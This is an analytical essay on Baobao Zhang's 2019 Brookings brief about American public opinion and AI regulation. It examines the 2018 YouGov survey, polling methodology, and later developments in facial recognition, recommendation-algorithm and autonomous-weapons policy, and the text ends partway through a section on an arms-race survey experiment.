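# Baobao Zhang's 2019 Brookings essay on public opinion and AI regulation

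## What the essay argues

*Public opinion lessons for AI regulation* is a short policy brief by the political scientist Baobao Zhang. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it on December 10, 2019. Zhang asks how the American public's views are likely to shape the rules for three uses of artificial intelligence: facial recognition by police, the software that chooses what people see on social media, and weapons that can identify and attack targets without human intervention. She reports that more than eight in ten Americans think AI needs careful management, but they disagree on how to regulate particular uses. Zhang suspects that on at least one of these uses, a small group of well-placed people could influence policy more than the public can.

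Zhang's data on attitudes to AI in general come from a survey she ran with Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 US adults for them in June 2018, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2019) reported the results the following January. The essay applies those results to policy, and also draws on polls by other organizations and news of what legislatures and companies were doing at the time.

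Zhang is now a professor at Syracuse University, which she joined in the fall of 2021, after writing the essay. Her CV lists two posts for 2019–2020, a postdoctoral fellowship in political science at MIT and a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Yale awarded her doctorate in 2020. Her Syracuse biography matches the CV. She had also been a research affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI since 2018, so she is citing her own work when the essay credits survey results to that center.

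The brief belongs to Brookings's "AI Governance" series, which Brookings describes as scholars identifying problems of governance and proposing remedies. Darrell West, who led the series, opened it on October 31, 2019, at the event *Ways to Mitigate Artificial Intelligence Problems*, and promised about two dozen papers that would explain AI to a general audience. The first three dealt with facial recognition, the history of regulation and product liability law. Two days after her brief came out, Zhang spoke at a Brookings panel on *Lessons of history, law, and public opinion for AI development*. The brief covers three policy fights in a few pages and gives most polls a sentence or two, which partly reflects the series' format. It offers less on remedies than the series description suggests, since Zhang mostly forecasts which rules are politically possible and says little about which ones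 would be good.

According to a disclosure at the end of the essay, Microsoft supported the Brookings initiative that produced the series, and Amazon, Facebook and Google gave Brookings general, unrestricted support. Brookings states that no donation influenced the findings. The essay mentions all three general donors unflatteringly. Facebook and Google's YouTube appear as platforms criticized for spreading misinformation, Google also appears for an AI ethics board that collapsed and a Pentagon contract it gave up, and Amazon appears as the owner of Ring, a doorbell-camera company with hundreds of police partnerships. The disclosure is most relevant to Zhang's remark that Americans trust tech companies more than the federal government to manage AI, but that result comes from the 2018 survey, which was funded by the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures.

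### The argument in order

Zhang begins with a survey question about whether AI, robots or both are technologies that "require careful management". The overwhelming majority of respondents agree that they do. But the question doesn't specify who should manage them or how, so someone who wants to ban police facial recognition can agree, as can someone who wants the police to use it under good internal rules. Zhang wants readers to notice how much people who agree with the general statement can still disagree about particular uses.

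Zhang then notes that most American adults accept police use of facial recognition, but that support is lower among young adults, Black Americans and Democrats, groups that also trust the police less in general. She says ethnic minorities and people on low incomes are the most likely to be harmed by such systems. A national percentage gives equal weight to people who face that risk and people who do not. It also averages opinion across places, which matters because a city council or state legislature can restrict its own police without waiting for Congress.

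Social media platforms have users in every state and abroad, so local rules suit them poorly and decisions about regulating them tend to fall to Congress. Zhang finds that many people in both parties are angry at the companies, but for different reasons. Democrats are most concerned about digital manipulation and consumer privacy, while Republicans complain of bias against conservatives. A rule about which political content an algorithm may promote would directly affect elections, and legislators who disagree about the problem are unlikely to agree on a remedy. Zhang concludes that party divisions will probably block federal rules of this kind, even though about half of the public wants more regulation of tech companies.

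In the last step of its argument, the essay suggests that mobilizing an influential group "may be more effective" than mobilizing the public at large, and it uses autonomous weapons as the example. According to Zhang, these weapons had caused no casualties by 2019, and researchers she cites doubted that campaigners could rouse the public against them as earlier campaigners had against landmines, whose victims were visible. But opponents of the weapons had already persuaded many machine learning researchers and some heads of tech companies, who build the key components and can refuse to do so.

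That suggestion is in some tension with the rest of the brief. In the facial recognition case, local public opposition makes regulation possible, and Zhang closes by saying that educating and mobilizing "the public or other relevant political actors" could bring about state or local laws, or self-regulation by companies. Reading her claim as conditional best reconciles the two. Public opinion counts for more where a local government can act on it than where the decision is national and the parties are split, or where the subject is remote from daily life and a few specialists hold some control over the technology. Zhang does not state this as a general rule, but each of her three cases fits one part of it.

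### Why these three cases

In the 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate 13 AI governance challenges, such as data privacy, hiring bias and an arms race with China. Respondents estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and said how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage it. Zhang chose her cases from issues that the public rated as either highly likely to affect Americans or important to manage. She adds that the debates around these cases touch on fairness, privacy and safety, which are recurring themes in published statements of AI ethics.

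The "or" makes this criterion easy to meet. Zhang and Dafoe found that all 13 challenges averaged between "somewhat important" and "very important", so any of them could have qualified on importance alone. Likelihood is more selective, but surveillance and digital manipulation easily meet that test, since both were among the four challenges that people rated highest on the two scales together. The other two, cyber attacks and data privacy, got no case study. Autonomous weapons were not among the four, and respondents thought them 7.6 percentage points more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States. Zhang seems to have chosen the weapons case for contrast, which is sensible because it lets her discuss a debate in which experts had organized and the public mostly had not.

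The survey items also match the cases only approximately. The surveillance item, as reprinted in Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), covers governments, companies and employers using AI to watch people through photos, messages and cameras, but does not mention police. The digital manipulation item is about bots and fake content, not the recommendation algorithms that choose which posts, videos or advertisements a user sees. High ratings for these items show that people worried about the general area of each case, but not what they thought of the specific technology.

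What Zhang expected in each case can be put briefly:

- On police facial recognition, she expected federal limits to be difficult because a national majority accepted the technology, and bans or moratoriums to remain possible in cities and states with strong opposition.
- On recommendation algorithms, she expected the split between the parties to keep Congress from acting and to leave the companies to regulate themselves, with the same political quarrels following them there.
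- On lethal autonomous weapons, she expected researchers and technology executives to have a better chance than the general public of bringing about a ban, or at least some regulation.

### What the evidence can support

Zhang draws on three sorts of evidence, which are not equally strong. The 2018 survey is the broadest. She and Dafoe used the same questions for all 13 challenges, so a reader can compare how much each one worried people. The survey also shows wide support for careful management, but it doesn't show which rules people want, because neither the careful-management question nor the ratings of importance offered respondents a choice between, say, a ban, a licensing scheme and voluntary standards. In their 2019 report, Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

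Polls on single issues come closer to an actual decision. Zhang cites several, from the Pew Research Center, Morning Consult, Ipsos and others, and uses them to compare parties, age groups and, in a few cases, two different years. Their weakness is that each has its own wording, sample and sponsor. On facial recognition, for example, Pew asked a national sample whether they trusted the police with the technology, while the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, part of an organization that was campaigning for limits, sponsored a poll of that state's voters on a moratorium on government use. Zhang takes the contrast as a sign that opinion probably differs by region. It may, but someone could trust the police and still want a pause until there are rules, so part of the gap could come from the questions. There was also little data over time to compare these polls with. In *What the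 public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025), Dreksler, Clare and colleagues still pointed to a lack of data tracking attitudes to AI over the years.

The remaining evidence consists of political events: city bans on facial recognition, stalled bills in Congress, and the protest by Google engineers that led the company to drop its Pentagon contract. These events prove that such outcomes are possible, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused them. A city may ban police facial recognition because most residents want a ban, or because a few well-organized groups do and hardly anyone objects. Zhang acknowledges that there was little polling below the national level, so she infers the strong local opposition in most of the places she discusses.

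Throughout the essay, Zhang infers what governments will do from what people tell pollsters, but none of the 2018 and 2019 poll results in the brief tests that inference. Respondents did not say whether AI would affect their vote or whether they would write to a legislator about it. Zhang explains her grounds for the inference more clearly in her other work. In the 2020 paper, she and Dafoe cite research by Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw on policy change in the American states between 1936 and 2014 as evidence that opinion has shaped policy. They expect the public to gain influence over AI as it did over immigration, trade and climate policy, though they concede that public opinion had not yet shaped much of the discussion about AI. In a 2020 talk, *How social science research can inform AI governance*, Zhang gave two reasons for studying these attitudes: people whom AI will affect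 ought to have a say, and their views may help researchers anticipate electoral politics. The Brookings brief mainly serves the second purpose. It makes a reasoned forecast, which later events can support or undermine.

### Some polling terms

A *topline* is the published percentage of all respondents who gave each answer to a question. Most headlines about polls report toplines. In her point about subgroups, Zhang in effect warns against relying on toplines alone.

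The *margin of error* describes how far a percentage may differ from the true figure because the pollster questioned a sample rather than everyone. It does not account for errors caused by badly worded questions. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,000 respondents and an even split, this is about 2.2 percentage points. For a subgroup of 200 people, it is about 6.9 points, which is why differences between small groups need caution. Comparing two polls combines the uncertainty of both. If each has 1,000 respondents, the margin on each figure is about 3.1 points, but the margin on the change between them is about 4.4. Pollsters also weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population, and the American Association for Public Opinion Research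 warns in *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) that this can increase the margin substantially.

Zhang and Dafoe ran a *survey experiment* on the idea of an AI arms race between the United States and China. In a survey experiment, randomly chosen groups see different wordings or messages, so differences in their answers show the effect of what they read. Respondents who read a short article about the dangers of such a race were slightly less supportive of spending more on military AI. A nationalist article and one that appealed to common humanity did not change views on policy. Such an experiment is good evidence that a message can change opinion right after people read it, but it doesn't show whether the effect would last through a real political campaign in which opponents respond.

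How a pollster chooses a sample matters as much as the sample's size. A *probability-based panel* is a group of people whom a pollster recruits by random selection, for instance from a list of home addresses, and then surveys repeatedly, usually online. For a *matched online panel*, the pollster starts with volunteers and picks a sample that resembles the population on traits such as age, race and education. YouGov did this for the 2018 survey. Matching corrects for those traits but may not correct for others. If people who volunteer for online surveys are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education, that difference could skew a poll about AI.

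Strictly, the margin of error applies only to probability samples, because the calculation assumes random selection, as AAPOR's *Understanding a credibility interval* explains. Pollsters who use volunteers can still publish a figure for uncertainty, but it rests on extra assumptions about how the volunteers compare with everyone else. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave one questionnaire to nearly 30,000 adults from three probability-based panels and three sources of volunteers, and published the results in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. That finding is an average over particular suppliers, so it does not show that the 2018 survey had any particular error. A bias of several points would still leave a majority above 80% as a majority, but it could erase a gap of three or four points between two groups, or between a YouGov poll and a Pew poll.

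## What the 2018 survey found on managing AI and trusting institutions

For the 2018 survey, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people from its online panel and matched them down to 2,000 on gender, age, race and education, using the Census Bureau's 2016 American Community Survey as the target. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's methodological appendix, YouGov then weighted the answers so that the sample also resembled the country by region and by vote in the 2016 presidential election.

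Zhang and Dafoe pre-registered nearly all of their analysis, which means they filed a public plan before looking at the data. This makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and publish only the statistically significant ones. Zhang and Dafoe did not pre-register their test of whether trust in institutions predicts support for AI, and they label it exploratory.

Half of the respondents finished the survey within 13 minutes. Each person rated five randomly chosen challenges from the list of 13, five institutions from a list of possible AI developers, and five from a list of possible AI managers, so each item has roughly 600 to 830 ratings. For an item with 750 ratings and an even split, the simple margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the full sample.

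### The careful-management question

Zhang and Dafoe took this question from a 2017 Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's opinion surveys, to compare Americans with Europeans. They also used it for a small survey experiment in which each respondent saw one of three randomly chosen statements: that AI and robots require careful management, that AI does, or that robots do. Respondents could totally agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, totally disagree, or say they didn't know.

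Of the 667 people who saw the statement about AI alone, 53.5% totally agreed and 30.9% tended to agree, which gives the 84% in Zhang's Brookings essay. Agreement was 81.5% among the 656 people who saw "AI and robots" and 82.0% among the 677 who saw only "robots". The 2019 report pools the three groups and gives 82%. Both figures are correct, and the essay uses the one closer to its subject. Zhang and Dafoe found no statistically significant difference between the wordings. The largest gap was about 3 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the higher figure for AI isn't evidence that Americans worry more about AI than about robots.

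In the European Union, 88% agreed in 2017. Most of the gap with the United States exists because more Americans answered "I don't know" (12%, against 5% of Europeans). Among those who gave an opinion, about 93% agreed in both places. Within the EU, agreement ranged from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands.

When the results came out, Hao (2019), in *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*, reported that Americans overwhelmingly agree AI should be regulated. That goes further than the survey question, which mentions neither government nor law. The question also doesn't mention drawbacks, such as slower development or higher prices, so agreeing commits a respondent to very little.

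Zhang and Dafoe make a similar jump in their 2020 paper, which says Americans feel that AI should be regulated but are unsure who should regulate it. Their evidence for this uncertainty is a 2018 Brookings poll by Darrell West, in which half of respondents didn't know, or wouldn't say, who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. People who don't know who should be in charge are unlikely to have settled views on a particular law.

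Many of the 82% who agreed that AI or robots need careful management also supported developing AI. In the 2018 survey, 41% of respondents supported developing it, 22% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Since only about 18% didn't agree that careful management is needed, more than half of the supporters must have agreed.

Respondents also did not rank AI among the world's most pressing dangers. Zhang and Dafoe asked them about 15 global risks, including wars, epidemics and food shortages. On average, respondents gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance of happening within ten years, compared with 69% for natural disasters. AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest estimate on the list.

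It is also unclear what people understood "AI" to mean. In another experiment, Zhang and Dafoe asked 493 respondents which of ten technologies use AI, without defining the term. About 63% picked virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36% picked Google Search and 28% picked film and book recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. Many people who wanted AI carefully managed may therefore not have been thinking about recommendation algorithms, although one of Zhang's three cases is about them.

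### Thirteen challenges of nearly equal importance

Respondents scored the importance of each AI governance challenge from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Zhang and Dafoe ranked the challenges by multiplying each one's average likelihood by its average importance. For effects in the United States, surveillance came first, followed by data privacy, digital manipulation and cyber attacks. Respondents gave each of these four a 66% to 69% chance, on average, of affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years. The other nine got between 55% and 62%.

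This ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood, because the importance scores range only from 2.47 for critical AI systems failures to 2.62 for data privacy. Based on the published distributions of answers, the simple margin of error on each score is about 0.05. Data privacy clearly scores higher than critical failures, but the order of most challenges in between could be due to chance.

Autonomous weapons ranked differently depending on the scale. Respondents gave them the third-highest importance score, 2.58, but the lowest likelihood of affecting Americans, about 55%. They came eleventh on the combined ranking.

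The wording of the items may have raised the importance scores and narrowed the differences between them. Each item described something that could go wrong, and several also named a remedy. The item on weapons opened with a call to ban their use, and the item on unemployment opened with guaranteeing a good standard of living to people who lose their jobs to automation. Someone who rated the weapons item "very important" might have wanted the ban, or might only have thought that such weapons are a serious issue. Because the question named tech companies and governments together, the answer also doesn't show which of them the respondent wanted to act.

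The item on critical failures scored lowest, which is strange because it mentioned accidents that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. People rated it slightly less important than "value alignment", an item about AI systems that unintentionally act against their users' values, for instance by hurting someone. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that respondents gave less weight to a catastrophe because they thought it unlikely. If so, the importance scores already include some judgment of likelihood, and multiplying the two scales counts likelihood twice.

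Ratings differed much more between groups of respondents than between challenges. Zhang and Dafoe report that 85% of the oldest respondents, those over 73, considered each challenge very important, against 40% of those under 38. The oldest group had only 176 members, and about 68 of them would have rated any one challenge. The resulting margin of error for a single item, 8 or 9 points, is far too small to account for the 45-point gap.

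The gap also remains in a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. On hiring bias, the model's baseline, people aged 73 and over scored 0.44 points higher than people under 38, about three times the difference in score between the most and least important challenges. People with a degree in computer science or engineering scored 0.35 points lower than others. The differences by race and party were small and not statistically significant.

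Zhang and Dafoe suggest that the age gap may explain another finding, that older Americans are less keen on developing AI. But the gap appears on nearly every challenge, so it could also partly reflect how older people answer surveys, if they choose the strongest option more readily whatever the subject.

These ratings are a poor guide to opinion about particular uses. Younger people were less likely than older people to call the challenges very important, but the polling in Zhang's essay found them less willing to trust the police with facial recognition. The general ratings alone would have suggested that younger people were less concerned. This supports Zhang's decision to use separate polls for her cases.

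### Whom people trusted

The survey had two questions about trust. The first was about people's confidence in an institution to develop AI in the best interests of the public, and the second was about their confidence in it to manage AI's development and use. The table gives the overall results for seven institutions on the second question. The Partnership on AI is an association of tech companies, academics and civil society groups. The survey gave the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as its example of a scientific organization.

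| Institution | A great deal or a fair amount of confidence | Not too much or none | Don't know | Respondents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tech companies | 41.8% | 45.0% | 12.8% | 758 |
| Partnership on AI | 39.0% | 42.2% | 18.6% | 780 |
| Non-government scientific organizations | 38.0% | 40.4% | 21.5% | 792 |
| United Nations | 28.7% | 58.0% | 12.6% | 802 |
| US federal government | 27.1% | 59.9% | 12.7% | 743 |
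| US state governments | 26.6% | 61.2% | 11.7% | 713 |
| Facebook | 21.2% | 65.5% | 13.1% | 741 |

The text of the 2019 report gives 41% for tech companies and 26% for the federal government. The sums in the table, which come from the report's appendix, are each about a point higher. The gap is about 15 points either way, and it is the basis for Zhang's comparison of the two in the essay.

A rough check shows that the gap is unlikely to be chance. For two separate groups of respondents, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

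1.96 × √(0.418 × 0.582/758 + 0.271 × 0.729/743) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 percentage points. This leaves out the effect of weighting, and it treats the two groups as entirely separate, when about 256 people probably rated both institutions. That overlap makes the margin a little narrower if people who trust one tend to trust the other, and a little wider if trust in one goes with distrust of the other. But the margin would have to triple to cover the gap. Zhang and Dafoe's averages, which do use the weights, point the same way: 1.33 for tech companies and 1.05 for the federal government on a scale from 0 to 3, each with a margin of 0.07.

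The essay's comparison is sound, but both scores are low. More people had little or no confidence in tech companies than had a fair amount or more. Individual companies scored below the 42% for "tech companies" in general, with Microsoft at 38%, Amazon at 35%, and Google and Apple at 33% each.

Timing may partly explain Facebook's result. The survey began on June 6, 2018, eight weeks after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Zhang and Dafoe respond that the distrust predated the scandal. They had run a pilot survey in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and confidence in Facebook was already substantially lower than in other institutions. The pilot is good evidence against the idea that the scandal created the gap, but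 it doesn't show how much the scandal widened it, because it drew on a different kind of sample.

The pilot also doesn't show whether news coverage affected other results. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were widely covering all four top-rated challenges at the time. Data privacy and digital manipulation might have scored lower in a year when they got less coverage.

Unfamiliar names also make the results harder to interpret. About one respondent in five answered "don't know" for the scientific organizations and the Partnership on AI, compared with about one in eight for tech companies and the federal government. This difference accounts for tech companies' small lead at the top of the table. Among people who gave an opinion, about 48% had confidence in tech companies, and the same share had confidence in the scientific organizations and in the Partnership, compared with 31% for the federal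 government. Even people who gave an opinion about the Partnership may have been reacting to the survey's one-line description, since few Americans can have known what it did.

People had the most confidence in university researchers, at 50%, and the US military, at 49%, to develop AI. Tech companies got 44%. In its summary of the results, the Center for the Governance of AI combined this question with the one about managing AI into a single ranking, with universities and the military at the top. But Zhang and Dafoe did not include either group in the question about managing AI, and confidence that university researchers will develop AI responsibly is not evidence that people want them to regulate it.

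The military's score also makes it harder to claim that Americans generally distrust government on AI. The "U.S. civilian government" scored 30% on the same question, almost 20 points below the military. Zhang's remark about the federal government is true of the item respondents saw, but naming a particular agency might have produced a different result. The survey did not name any civilian regulator, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices.

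Zhang and Dafoe also note that their questions cover only one part of trust, whether an institution would act in the public interest. They suggest that later surveys also ask about competence, transparency and honesty. The distinction matters for regulation because someone who thinks an agency is well-meaning but incompetent may want to give it more expert staff, while someone who thinks it is corrupt may not want it involved at all.

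### Whether distrust means opposition

The studies that Zhang and Dafoe review suggest that low trust could either raise or lower support for regulation. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2010 that people who distrust others tend to want more government regulation, even when they think the government is corrupt. In 2015 Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba, using more survey data, found that people favour government regulation when they trust the government more than major companies. Americans in the 2018 survey trusted tech companies more than the government. If Pitlik and Kouba's pattern held for AI, that would reduce support for federal rules.

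Studies of earlier technologies link trust to acceptance. People who trusted scientists and regulators were more willing to accept genetically modified foods, and Americans with less confidence in nanotechnology's business leaders thought the technology was riskier. Zhang and Dafoe expected that AI might be similar, since the public also has to rely on experts to judge its risks.

Zhang and Dafoe tested whether trust in institutions predicts support for developing AI, using a regression on 10,000 ratings, five from each respondent. They measured support from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) and grouped the institutions into US government, international bodies, companies and others. None of the coefficients for these groups was larger than 0.03 in either direction, and none was statistically significant. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that trust in institutions does not predict support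 for developing AI, unlike in the studies of genetically modified foods and nanotechnology.

This result deserves less weight than the rest of the survey, both because the analysis was exploratory and because the regression may have left out the trust rating. The published tables show a coefficient for each type of institution but none for the rating itself. They also report 79 degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of terms in the model. Four types of institution, 19 demographic terms and all the combinations of the two account for exactly 79, leaving no term for trust. If the rating is missing, the regression only compares people asked to rate companies with people asked to rate other institutions. Because the survey assigned institutions at random, the difference between those groups would be near zero however closely trust and support were related.

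The printed tables can't settle whether trust is linked to support for AI, but the survey data are public, and another researcher could rerun the test with the rating included. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the link as unknown than as absent. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) later described the relationship between trust and the perceived risks of AI as neglected in empirical work.

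## The three case studies and what happened next

### Police facial recognition

Zhang's forecast for facial recognition starts from a June 2019 Pew survey in which 56% of American adults trusted the police to use the technology. Next TV's *Pew*, a trade-press summary of the results, reports that this trust was much higher among people aged 65 and over (76%) than among those aged 18 to 29 (42%). In Route Fifty's *More than Half of Americans Trust Law Enforcement to Use Facial Recognition* (2019), a Pew researcher explained that Black and Hispanic adults were less accepting than white adults, and Democrats less than Republicans. Zhang's main evidence of regional differences was the poll for the ACLU of Massachusetts, in which 79% of the state's voters backed a moratorium on government use.

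She also thought opinion could change as criticism of the technology became more prominent, citing Morning Consult data showing that opposition rose 16 points between 2018 and 2019. But in Morning Consult's later *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025), support for facial recognition in general rose from 42% of registered voters in June 2019 to 48% in August 2025. Each poll had a margin of error of 2 points, so the margin on the change is about 3, and the rise is probably real. In 2025, a majority approved of police use. Young people were among those who warmed to the technology most, and their views are now closer to those of older people. The gap between the parties doubled from 6 points to 12.

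Pew asked a different question in a later survey. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 46% of adults thought widespread police use would be a good idea for society, 27% thought it a bad idea and 27% weren't sure. This isn't a 10-point fall from 2019, because trusting the police with a tool and wanting them to use it widely are different things. The survey is more useful for what people would accept:

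- 63% accepted police scanning people as they enter large events, and 61% accepted it at protests.
- 68% did not accept police scanning people as they walk down the street.
- 70% said a match should not be enough for an arrest if there was even a small chance of error.

Black adults were far more likely than white adults (48% to 18%) to think police would definitely use the technology to monitor Black and Hispanic neighborhoods much more than others. Yet majorities across racial and ethnic groups favored its use to monitor protests, according to Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* (2022). Zhang was right that the national figure hides differences between groups, but most members of a less supportive group can still favor a particular use.

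The state laws that followed resemble these conditional answers. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted 12 states with limits on police use in 2022 and 15 by the end of 2024. Seven states forbid police to arrest someone based only on a match. Montana and Utah generally require a warrant, and Maryland allows searches only for listed serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell defendants about them. Laperruque works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for such limits, but the industry's count is similar, with 13 states and 23 localities listed in the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). The totals depend on what qualifies, and Laperruque includes New Jersey, for example, where the rule comes from a court decision. Limits on private companies are more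 common. According to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025), 23 states restrict the mass collection of biometric data.

Zhang expected regulation where local opposition was strong. That fits the first bans on facial recognition, in San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville. It fits Montana, Utah and Alabama less well, because they are conservative states and nothing in her essay suggests that opposition was strong there. Their legislators may have found rules on how police use facial recognition easier to support than a ban. Some limits didn't depend on public opinion. Detroit's came from a legal settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match.

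Massachusetts comes closest to a direct test because Zhang had poll data from the state. According to the Montana Legislature's *Other States on Facial Recognition*, the state's 2020 police reform law banned public agencies other than the Registry of Motor Vehicles from using facial recognition but let police request searches. Laperruque lists Massachusetts among four states that require a warrant, a court order or probable cause. The law stopped short of the pause that 79% of voters had endorsed. A later bill, the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), went to the House Ways and Means Committee in October 2025 and was still there the following August.

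The essay didn't anticipate how easily local restrictions could be undone. Virginia ended its ban on local police use a year after approving it, and Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) linked such reversals there and elsewhere to rising crime and more lobbying by developers. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, but in July 2022, after a half-year in which the city led the nation in murders, its council restored police use under new rules, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). Three years later, according to Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025), the council was considering whether to authorize live facial recognition from a private network of more than 200 cameras. California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras, one of Zhang's examples of successful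 regulation, expired in January 2023, and the legislature has not renewed it.

In March 2024, voters in San Francisco, the first American city to ban police use of facial recognition, approved Proposition E, which loosened controls on police surveillance. The vote was not specifically about facial recognition. EFF (2024), a digital rights group that opposed the measure, complained that it lets police try out any surveillance technology for a year without approval or oversight.

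Some places have moved toward tighter limits. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that Milwaukee's police department stopped using facial recognition in February 2026, after residents had spoken against it at a city commission and less than a year after the department acknowledged using it. Tempe, Arizona, banned a related technology, automated license plate readers, according to De Young (2026) in *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*. As Zhang expected, opponents still win limits mainly in states and cities, but those bans can end within a few years.

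Her federal forecast has held, as Congress has passed no general law on police use of facial recognition. In February 2026 four Democrats introduced a bill to stop the immigration agencies ICE and CBP from using it, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026). In September a group of Democrats reintroduced a broader moratorium covering all federal agencies. It would also make some police grants conditional on states and cities adopting similar rules, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

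Zhang's explanation for the inaction is less well supported. She thought national support for police use would make federal regulation difficult, but people can support police use and still want it regulated. In the Pew Research Center survey, 49% wanted federal agencies to play a major role in setting standards for police, including 61% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. Republicans mostly worried that government would go too far in regulating, and Democrats that it would not go far enough. That looks more like the party split Zhang describes in her social media case than general contentment.

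Federal inaction also matters more than it did in 2019 because federal agents now use facial recognition on the street. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* describes mobile tools that ICE agents use to photograph people and check their faces against government databases. States cannot regulate this. A state can forbid its own police to run facial recognition on body-camera video, but federal agents in the same operation can still do so.

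### Recommendation algorithms

In the social media case study, Zhang cited a poll in which 51% of Americans wanted more regulation of tech companies, and others in which Republicans and Democrats disagreed about what was wrong. Among Republicans, 54% thought it very likely that platforms censor political viewpoints, and 20% of Democrats agreed. Most Democrats (53%) thought the big companies supported liberal and conservative views equally, compared with 28% of Republicans.

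Little of this concerns recommendation algorithms specifically. People who complain of censorship may mean deleted posts or suspended accounts. The only poll in the Brookings essay on regulating recommendations, a 2017 Harvard/Harris Poll, showed the public evenly split on rules about political affiliation or viewpoint. So the essay's argument about deadlock depends mostly on the parties' general complaints about the companies.

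Republicans and Democrats still disagree, but somewhat less than before. When Pew repeated the censorship question in early 2024, 93% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats thought it at least somewhat likely that platforms censor political views, up from 85% and 62% in 2018. This shared suspicion doesn't necessarily bring the parties closer to agreeing on a law, since they may disagree about whose views are being censored.

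Through the end of 2025, Congress had passed no general law on how platforms recommend content. The most instructive failure is the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to guard against certain harms to minors and let minors opt out of personalized recommendations. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. Zhang predicted the outcome correctly, but the two parties' different priorities don't fully explain why a bill with 91 Senate votes failed. House Republican leaders had doubts about its effect on free speech, and tech companies lobbied against it.

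Congress did legislate on one company's algorithm. In April 2024 it required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or see it banned. To qualify, a sale had to end cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. Many members of both parties supported the law because they feared Chinese influence. The law set no standard for what an American company's algorithm may promote.

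States have been much more active than the essay suggested they would be. Zhang thought platforms were harder to manage locally than facial recognition because their users are everywhere. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require a parent's consent before minors can be shown "addictive feeds", which select posts using data about the user. A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025. Legislators could regulate recommendation algorithms to protect children without first settling whether the algorithms favor the left or the right.

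In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to limit how large platforms moderate political speech. Republicans controlled both state governments, so the party division that blocks such a law in Congress didn't stop them. Both laws were challenged in court. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent the cases back for more analysis, and the majority wrote that the First Amendment generally protects a platform's choices about what to include in a feed. The essay doesn't discuss this constraint, which might rule out a law on political content even if both parties agreed on it.

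Zhang also expected political disputes to extend to companies' self-regulation, and that prediction has held up well. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced the end of its US fact-checking program. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, a complaint Republicans had made for years.

### Lethal autonomous weapons

In the 2019 Ipsos survey that Zhang cites, a slim majority of Americans opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war, up 7 points from a year earlier. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, commissioned the survey, so this is another poll whose sponsor wanted a particular policy.

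A newer poll included a middle option, researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, published results from 1,976 adults interviewed online on February 25, 2026. Only 21% favored deploying the weapons, while 49% supported the middle option. The question is too different from the Ipsos one to show a trend, but the results suggest that support for actual use is low.

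Experiments help explain that combination. Zhang notes that support for autonomous weapons rises when people hear that other countries or armed groups are developing them, a finding from a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Someone can dislike a weapon and still not want their country to be the only one without it. This is a serious problem for campaigners, because a government that wants the weapons can nearly always point to a rival.

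The arms race experiment in the 2018 survey tested messages on both sides. Zhang and Dafoe told all respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing further. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a National Security Council official.
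- The article on risks warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
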